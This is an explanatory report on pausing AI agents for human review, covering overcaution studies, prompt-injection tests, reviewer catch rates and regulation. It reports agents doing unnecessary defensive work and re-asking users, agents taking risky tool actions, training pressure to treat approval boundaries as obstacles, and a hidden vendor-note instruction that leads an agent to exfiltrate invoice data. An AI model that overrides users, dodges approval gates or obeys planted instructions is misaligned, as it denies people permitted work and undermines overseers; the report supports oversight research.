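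### Do agents act on the risks they know about?

In August 2025, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what models knew about a risk with what they did when they faced it. They used 328 records in which an agent had taken a risky action with simulated tools, and gave nine models three tests:

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
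|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a general description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record contained a risk | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky action | 5–26% |

The gap is large, but the tests exaggerate it somewhat. Every record contained a risk, so the first two tests measured misses but not false alarms, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on both. The researchers had also selected situations in which agents had already acted badly, which made low scores on the third test more likely.

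Tang and colleagues then added a step that summarised the situation in general terms, after which a separate copy of the same model checked the agent's actions before execution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 18% of the execution tests unaided, 55% with safety instructions, and 80% with the checker. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, went from 16% to 69% with instructions and 78% with the checker. Much of the problem was therefore that the models didn't apply what they knew unless prompted.

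Newer models often do better against planted attacks. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in 288 runs. The agent never proposed an unauthorised action, so the test couldn't show whether its protective gate would block one.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had a similar problem. In 72 simulated scenarios, each run ten times, no planted instruction succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so auto mode had very little to prevent. The effect was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

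Resisting a planted instruction is a narrower skill than judging risk. AURA-Eval showed that models often fail to respond to a change in circumstances even when there is no attacker.

### When agents are too careful

An agent can also take precautions against a risk that it has good reason to ignore. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 pairs of coding tasks built from real software projects. The tasks in each pair differed only by a fact that made a precaution unnecessary, such as a statement that an automated system already ran the tests. Eight recent models attempted each task three times, for 9,600 runs in total. Another model judged whether each run included the unnecessary precaution, and its judgments matched human labels in 96.5% of a sample of 200.

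Even when they had the relevant fact, the models did unnecessary defensive work in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Claude Opus 5 the highest. More successful models did not reliably do less unnecessary work, and 92.7% of the runs with such work still passed their tests, so ordinary measures of success would not detect the problem.

How well the models responded depended on the kind of fact:

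| Fact that made the precaution unnecessary | Without the fact | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure could not happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else was responsible for the check | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user had specified how much checking to do | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user had accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The models responded well to clear limits and decisions from the user, but telling them that another person or system would do the check made almost no difference. An agent may therefore repeat checks that its harness already performs.

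Twenty developers rated 800 successful runs on a five-point scale. Runs with unnecessary precautions averaged 2.58, and the others averaged 3.85. The developers would have accepted 38% of the first group without changes, compared with 78% of the second.

These percentages include extra tests, backups and code, so they are not rates of unnecessary pauses. The last row comes closest to such a rate because it includes agents asking the user to reconfirm a decision. When the user had accepted the risk, Opus 5 took unnecessary precautions in 70.7% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 5.3%. If the wholesaler relied on the agent's own caution to trigger pauses, changing the model could greatly change the clerk's workload.

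### The agent's confidence or a separate evaluator?

A harness could ask the agent to rate its confidence and pause when the rating is low. This takes little extra computation, and the agent has information that a separate evaluator may lack. For example, an agent that has read the invoice may detect that two suppliers match it. Auto mode's classifier would probably miss that ambiguity because it never receives tool results.

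But confidence that an action will succeed is different from confidence that it is safe. The invoice agent could be 99% sure that it is paying the account in Harrow's record, and be right, but still pay the fraudster, whose account number it has just entered there.

The agent's training may also lead it to underestimate the need for a pause. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to have a separate agent review Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's explanation, as quoted by Claw Times, is that training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

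Claw Times also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests in OpenAI's internal use. It therefore rarely blocked requests, but the approval rate doesn't measure its accuracy. If nearly all requests are harmless, an accurate evaluator and one that approves everything will have similar approval rates.

The experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. The same model did better when a separate copy of it checked the agent's actions than when the agent had only safety instructions, so separating the roles can help even without a better model. However, the checker also had a summary of the situation and could send the agent back for another attempt, so the separation may not explain the whole gain. They didn't test the agent's stated confidence as a trigger.

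For the wholesaler, the evidence favours using a separate evaluator for payments and also pausing when the agent has doubts. If the agent is unsure which supplier sent an invoice, it should ask even when the evaluator rates the payment as low-risk. If the evaluator flags a payment, the agent should pause even when it is confident.

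## Do human reviewers catch harmful actions at a pause?

Reviewers stop some harmful actions but approve many others. In three experiments from 2026, people refused between about 14% and 76% of the actions they should have refused. The range is wide partly because the experiments used different people and actions. The 70% catch rate assumed so far for the wholesaler's clerk is near the top of that range.

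### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The clerk who stopped the Harrow payment had all four. She could see both account numbers, had time to ring the supplier, knew to use the phone number in the old record, and could reject the payment without asking anyone.

Reviewers often need information about more than the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

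A reviewer's authority depends on both formal powers and incentives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back staged actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that companies choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For example, if the wholesaler judges its clerk by how many invoices she pays on time, refusing a payment counts against her.

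### Approval fatigue and automation bias

*Approval fatigue* sets in when reviewers receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because nearly all the requests are harmless, reviewers learn that looking closely rarely changes their decision, and they start to approve by habit.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This can happen on the clerk's first request of the day. She may approve it because the agent has matched the invoice to a supplier and she assumes that it also checked the account. Her approval then adds nothing to the agent's judgement. Sending her fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't give her any new reason to doubt the agent.

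Mitchell and colleagues also describe a problem that develops more slowly, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the *irony of automation* in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. A clerk who hasn't handled a change of bank details herself for a year may no longer think to ring the old number. This is plausible for agents, but much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own reports.

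### Three experiments on catching harmful actions

The largest experiment is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

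Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early in a session approved it.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so reviewers with more at stake, such as a clerk handling her employer's money, might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier works better than manual approval. Still, a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

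Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and assigned each volunteer one of four kinds of approval request:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
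| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have reduced harmful approvals further. The adjusted rate was 7.9 percentage points lower in the last row than in the row before it, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

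The extra information roughly doubled the time per decision, and volunteers refused more legitimate requests. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one harmful payment in every 23 requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants used one of three arrangements:

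| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about under those rules. That approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups', because people who chose "never" for a category weren't asked about it. Yan also recruited some participants directly into this group, so assignment was not fully random.

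Some of the unrequested actions were harmless. Of the 34 people who approved actions one by one, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 let it read private messages. Yan's catch rates therefore partly measure how much initiative people will accept from an agent.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent on websites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

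### How people review agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the output, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". They had enough time and information to review the code but didn't know Go well enough to judge it.

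Others were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues depended on the code. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from many more people. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

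Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Intervening after something goes wrong also works better for code, which a developer can usually restore, than for a bank transfer.

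Some people respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

### Why a high approval rate can be reasonable

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

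The wholesaler in the previous section's example could learn very little from its clerk's approval rate. Of the 209 pauses, 200 concerned harmless actions and 9 concerned harmful ones, so a perfect reviewer would approve 95.7%. A reviewer who caught 70% of the harmful actions and never refused a harmless one would approve 97.0%, and one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%.

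Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users are therefore willing to refuse, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest more useful signs of fading attention: reviews get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, or the reviewer stops asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. These signs can suggest that a reviewer has stopped checking, but they don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

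### What the clerk achieves in seven hours

At two minutes each, the 209 pauses take the clerk 418 minutes, or about seven hours. She catches 70% of the nine harmful actions the evaluator flagged, which is 6.3 of the original ten, and approves the other 2.7. The evaluator did not flag the tenth, so she never reviewed it.

The combined catch rate is the evaluator's rate multiplied by the reviewer's:

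0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

A perfect evaluator would raise this only to 70%. The table shows what happens if the clerk performs like the people in the experiments instead:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions prevented, out of ten | Loss prevented at €9,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | €4,000 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 1.2 | €12,000 |
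| 59.6% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | 5.4 | €50,000 |
| 70% (the assumption so far) | 6.3 | €59,000 |
| 75.8% (Hossain and colleagues' best version) | 6.8 | €64,000 |

The 209 pauses cost €1,254, so they pay for themselves even in the first row. The greater danger is that a finance manager might raise the agent's payment limit because they believe the controls stop 63% of harmful payments, when the true figure could be under 5%.

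The clerk's speed is a rough sign of how carefully she checks. If she took 16 seconds per request, like the volunteers who saw only a short description, she would finish all 209 in under an hour, which is too little time to ring many suppliers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait. When the queue grows too long, the company should pause low-priority agents or add reviewers so that the clerk doesn't have to keep up by checking less.

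### How much does review cost?

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for business leaders, reports that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent for banking customer service. Tokens, the units of text for which a company pays the model's provider, account for 20 to 25%. An executive at the database company MongoDB cites the oversight figure in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*.

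McKinsey doesn't describe a sample or method for the figure, so it is best treated as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of agent. The figure also excludes fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

Oversight can make up a large share of the total cost without being expensive. If oversight costs €75 and tokens cost €25, halving the price of tokens raises oversight from 75% to 86% of the total, even though the amount of reviewing stays the same. In McKinsey's own illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30.

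McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. In the example of 209 pauses, cutting false alarms from 200 to 20 would save the clerk six hours.

### Fewer pauses or a review of everything?

If the clerk reviewed all 10,000 actions, she would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. At a 70% catch rate, she would stop seven harmful actions, compared with 6.3 if she reviewed only the flagged ones. But if thousands of harmless requests wore down her attention and her catch rate fell below 63%, she would do far more work and stop fewer harmful actions. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers makes this a serious possibility.

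In Yan's second group, the model removed eight of the 18 prompts, all for actions the task required, and still sent every unrequested action to the user. Participants should therefore have refused seven of the ten remaining prompts, but they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than the people who saw all 18. They spent only about two minutes on decisions, so they had little time to tire. Removing harmless prompts might still help over a long working day, but the result suggests that it won't by itself make people stricter.

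Another advantage of broad review is that it doesn't depend on the evaluator noticing the danger. A company may also need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as the article in The Business Times points out.

The wholesaler would probably do best to have a short list of payments that always require a pause, such as those to newly changed accounts, and let the evaluator decide which other payments to pause. The list protects against the evaluator's mistakes where the loss would be greatest, and keeping it short leaves the clerk time to make phone calls.

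### Do the proposed remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies, mostly from research on other kinds of automation. They argue for using several together but do not test them on people who oversee agents.

People seem to engage with the plans they review, as the 39% rejection rate suggests. But the reviewer may then assume the agent followed the plan, which is one of the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found. A company that relies on plan review needs a separate check that the agent's actions match the plan. For the invoice agent, plan review comes too early to reveal a fraudulent account number.

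Sampling works better for checking the reviewer than for stopping harm. Suppose the clerk has wrongly approved 3 of 203 payments. A colleague who rechecks 50 of them at random has a 57% chance of including at least one of the three, but the money has already gone. If one of the 9,791 actions that the evaluator didn't flag is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including it.

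Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. The wholesaler could add 20 fake requests with altered bank details to the clerk's queue and set the harness to discard them whether or not she approves them. Reviewing them would take her about 40 minutes. If she caught 14, her measured catch rate would be 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Twenty cases would still be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches 5%.

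The fakes have to resemble real fraud, or the clerk will learn to spot the fakes instead. The wholesaler should also count the good payments the clerk refuses, since she could catch every fake by refusing every payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

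Rotation addresses fatigue. If attention falls after about 50 prompts, the wholesaler could split the 209 requests into five sessions or share them between two people. This would not have helped most of Anthropic's testers, who missed the dangerous command even early on. Rotation can also protect the clerk's skills if she spends some of her time processing invoices without the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that people keep making a proportion of decisions themselves.

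For automation bias, a more direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The clerk could look up Harrow's account number and type it in before seeing the number the agent wants to pay. If the two differ, the harness can refuse the payment until she has phoned the supplier. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on automation. The wholesaler could reserve this check for payments to changed accounts.

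## What do laws and official frameworks require?

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and a way to stop the system, but only for high-risk AI systems and not before December 2027. The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Singapore's guidance and the World Economic Forum's template for authorising agents are voluntary, but much more specific than the Act about where an agent should pause.

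### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop a system or put it on the market, from *deployers*, which use it. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the basic duty on providers, which is to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use.

Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

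- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Reaching a "safe state" requires more than ending a process. When the clerk stopped the invoice agent after three of five payments, the agent halted, but arguably not in a safe state, because nobody knew whether the third payment had gone through.

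Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention pauses or require a system to wait before it acts. But it does require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output, which is of little use once a bank transfer has gone out. The provider of a high-risk agent that takes irreversible actions would therefore probably need to build in a pause before them, though this is an inference from the wording. The article gives no method for choosing which actions need a pause.

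The provision on automation bias covers only people's awareness of the bias, not how many errors they catch. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's testing might have done the same after a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the uneven division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the deployer sets the reviewer's workload and targets.

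Deployers have duties of their own. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets a provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to implement. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's practitioner guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

### When Article 14 applies, and to which systems

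The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products.

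Paying suppliers doesn't fit any of these examples. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component, but under the Omnibus that definition excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience. The invoice agent is therefore probably not high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it even after December 2027.

An agent doesn't fall into the category just because it is autonomous or controls money. A simple program that ranks job applicants may be included even though an agent that could empty the wholesaler's bank account may not be.

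One duty applies regardless of category. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus weakened this, so they now have to take measures to help staff learn about it. If the wholesaler operates in the EU, it has to do something to help the clerk understand the agent, but it can choose what.

### Singapore's framework for agents

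IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

IMDA first asks organisations to assess whether an agent suits the task, based on how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. The invoice agent scores badly on both because it moves money, its payments are hard to reverse, and it reads emails from strangers. This assessment covers the whole use case before deployment, so it can show that payments need a control but can't pick out the Harrow payment from the other 400.

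The framework's advice on human approval comes closer to that. It recommends approval for four kinds of action:

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Irreversible | Making payments, deleting data permanently | Any bank transfer |
| Atypical | A delivery route twice as long as the median | An invoice for three times the usual amount |
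| Chosen by the user | Purchases above a certain amount | A limit that the finance manager sets |

IMDA calls all of these "checkpoints", but a pause for an atypical action is risk-triggered, because spotting such an action requires a contextual evaluation. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, works this way. Even if a developer has permanently approved a type of command, the assistant can ask again when a later command of that type looks suspicious.

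The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes a more autonomous arrangement in which only payments above a preset amount need it. It doesn't specify which to use, so the wholesaler has to choose.

IMDA also recommends denying an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. For serious alerts, an organisation may halt the agent until a person has looked at the problem. For a catastrophic malfunction, the organisation should consider shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

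#### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA wants organisations to check regularly that human oversight still works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how long they take. Few rejections may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, and quick answers may point to fatigue or automation bias.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 209 pauses, even a perfect reviewer would reject only about 4%, so a low rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean careless reviewing. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', but a company with one clerk can't make that comparison. The wholesaler would learn more from planted test cases.

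#### Two companies' approaches

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and the maximum amount it can transfer. Secure hardware checks each action and blocks anything outside those limits. The hardware also holds the salaries and account numbers, so the agent works only with reference codes.

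This last feature would suit the wholesaler. An agent that could only ask to pay "supplier 214" couldn't type in an account number from a fraudster's email. Someone would still have to approve changes to the stored numbers, because otherwise the fraudster could try to get those changed instead. The ceiling on transfers is easier to set for payroll than for invoices, because payroll varies little from month to month. The case study describes the design but reports no test results.

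Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. Dayos doesn't let the agent handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Considering whether a person can realistically review each step is a useful addition to the usual risk factors.

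### Runtime safeguards for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, has addressed agents in two texts. From November 2025 to January 2026, it consulted on one of them, a draft of guidelines on AI risk management. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the draft asks financial institutions to test AI in proportion to the risk of each use and to ensure staff have the necessary skills.

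On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial companies published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it covers what an agent may do, how to assess a proposed action before execution, and what records to keep. It also addresses when to activate human oversight, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. The framework essentially combines contextual risk evaluation with pauses triggered by risk.

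Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that checks happen at runtime because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Each institution sets its own limits in advance, and the safeguards keep the agent within them.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or an indication of future rules. Fintech News Singapore reports that it is aimed at agents that take actions such as initiating payments or submitting trading orders. The invoice agent also initiates payments, but the wholesaler is not a financial institution. The wholesaler's bank could follow SAFR for its own agents and still receive a valid payment instruction from the wholesaler's deceived agent.

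### A written record of what an agent may do

Many companies can describe what their agent can do but not what it is allowed to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a template for recording both, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). It is voluntary and open to any organisation. Each profile covers one deployment, so an agent that does two jobs needs two profiles.

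The profile has seven sections:

- A: the agent's identity and scope
- B: the workflow, systems and data around it
- C: its authority
- D: the technical controls
- E: the test evidence
- F: monitoring, incidents and changes
- G: approvals and the schedule for renewing them

Section C matters most for pauses. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and includes a register of *consequential events*, meaning those with a significant effect, such as a financial or legal one. For each one, the company records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and where to escalate it. A shortened version for the invoice agent might look like this:

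| Action | Status | Reversible? | Check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a familiar account within the limit | Permitted | Rarely | The harness compares the payment with past ones | The harness |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Conditional | Yes, while pending | Pause | Clerk |
| Pay a newly changed account | Conditional | Rarely | Pause, then a call to the old number | Clerk |
| Open the payroll folder | Prohibited | No, once the agent has read the data | Stop | Finance manager, before any restart |

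The World Economic Forum accepts fixed rules in code as checkpoints, without a person involved, when there are too many actions to review by hand. A company that reports "a checkpoint on every payment" may therefore have no human approving payments.

The template partly guards against the profile becoming mere paperwork, which could easily happen. Section D is complete only when the controls work in the production system, nobody can bypass them in normal operation, and the company has tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and shutting it down safely. No critical limit may depend solely on another AI system for its safety. In systems with several agents, an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't hold.

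The World Economic Forum suggests that the profile could also provide evidence of compliance with Article 14. The profile could help a provider or deployer show who oversees the system and how they stop it, though completing the template doesn't by itself satisfy the law. The promised benefits, such as faster deployment at lower risk, are aims, not measured results. Seven sections are a lot for a wholesaler with one agent, but the template allows less detail where the risk is lower.

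### Guidance from NIST and cybersecurity agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The World Economic Forum draws on the framework for the principle that named people should be accountable for a system throughout its life. The Forum also cites NIST's emphasis on testing systems realistically before deployment and tying the results to a specific version. If the wholesaler changed its agent's model, it would need to test the agent's pauses and stops again.

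Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has issued a draft addendum on securing AI agents. IMDA refers organisations to it for *taint tracing*, a way of mapping how untrusted data moves through a system. At the wholesaler, the map would run from an incoming email to a supplier's record, then to a payment.

### What the invoice agent would need

For the payment to Harrow's supposed new account, the texts lead to the following:

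| Control | Under Article 14 | In voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before the payment | Not explicit, even for high-risk systems | IMDA recommends approval for irreversible or atypical actions; the World Economic Forum template would record the payment as conditional |
| Stop function | Required for high-risk systems only | IMDA recommends ways to halt the agent and take it offline; the World Economic Forum also wants the company to test them |
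| Contextual evaluation of the payment | Not explicit | SAFR proposes assessing actions before execution; IMDA covers atypical ones |
| Check on the reviewer | Awareness of automation bias, for high-risk systems only | IMDA recommends audits; the World Economic Forum recommends exercises with known answers |

None of these texts specifies how large a payment can be before the agent pauses, how long the clerk has to answer, or how many fraudulent payments she should catch in a test. The wholesaler has to set these numbers itself.

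The legal requirements could also change even if the software stayed the same. If the wholesaler let the same agent sort applications for warehouse jobs, Article 14 would probably apply to that work from 2 December 2027, because employment is on the list of high-risk uses. Under the World Economic Forum's approach, this new task would need its own profile and approval before the agent started, which would give someone a reason to check the law first.

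## How do these controls differ from architectural maturity?

A short script can have a good enforced pause even when a much more elaborate agent has none. Most people would still call the elaborate agent more mature, which makes it sound safer.

"Architectural maturity" has no agreed definition. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) surveys maturity models for agents and finds that they grade quite different things. One grades twelve areas of governance, Microsoft's covers strategy and culture as well as technology, and some consultancies rank agents by how independently they work. A workable definition of the term is how developed and dependable a system's technical structure is, including its planning, memory, tools, orchestration and monitoring.

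It helps to separate three questions:

| Question | Name | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How developed is the system? | Architectural maturity | Design documents, crash records, results on ordinary tasks |
| How well established is the organisation's oversight of agents? | Governance maturity | Policies, named owners, training records |
| Does this control work on this action? | None; it is a test result | An attempt to take the action without approval |

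A good answer to one question is weak evidence of good answers to the others. The wholesaler could have a written policy on changed bank details and an agent that never crashes, and still lose £18,400 because the payment tool doesn't check for an approval.

### Two invoice agents

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent is a 300-line script that a contractor wrote. It has one model, three tools and a plain text log. It keeps no memory between runs, and if it crashes, someone has to work out which invoices it had finished. But its payment tool looks up when the supplier's bank details last changed and compares the amount with past invoices. If either looks unusual, the tool saves the exact payment to disk and emails the clerk. Only a separate approval program holds the bank credential.

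A larger distributor has built a platform where five agents divide the same work. One agent plans, and the others read invoices, match them to orders, update supplier records and make payments. The platform keeps three years of supplier history, retries failed steps and shows every tool call on a live dashboard. The payment agent pays each invoice as soon as the planning agent marks it as ready.

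Both companies buy from Harrow Packaging, and the fraudster sends both of them the invoice with the new bank details.

| Step | The wholesaler's script | The distributor's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Misreads the scanned order number, which the clerk corrects | Reads everything correctly |
| New bank details | Saves a pending change | Updates the supplier's record |
| Check before payment | Finds a new account and an unusual amount | Confirms that the account on the invoice matches the record |
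| Payment | Waits for the clerk, who rings Harrow and refuses it | Reaches the bank within a minute |
| Afterwards | Nothing to recover | The dashboard flags an unusual amount |

The platform's check passes because one of its own agents has just copied the fraudster's account number into the record. The dashboard alert is correct and will help the distributor trace what happened, but the money has already gone.

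The platform is better at nearly everything else. If the distributor added the script's check to its own payment tool, it would have the better system overall. But the platform's quality would not help the distributor notice that the check is missing.

Monitoring and pausing also tend to come in separate products. Telukunta and colleagues examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents. Of the nine products for monitoring and evaluating agents, eight fully covered day-to-day operations, but only one fully covered human oversight, which includes approval gates and kill switches. All seven products for orchestrating agents fully covered oversight. A company could therefore buy excellent monitoring and still have no way to pause an agent. These ratings come from documentation, so the products may do more or less than the ratings suggest.

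### Architecture and autonomy as separate choices

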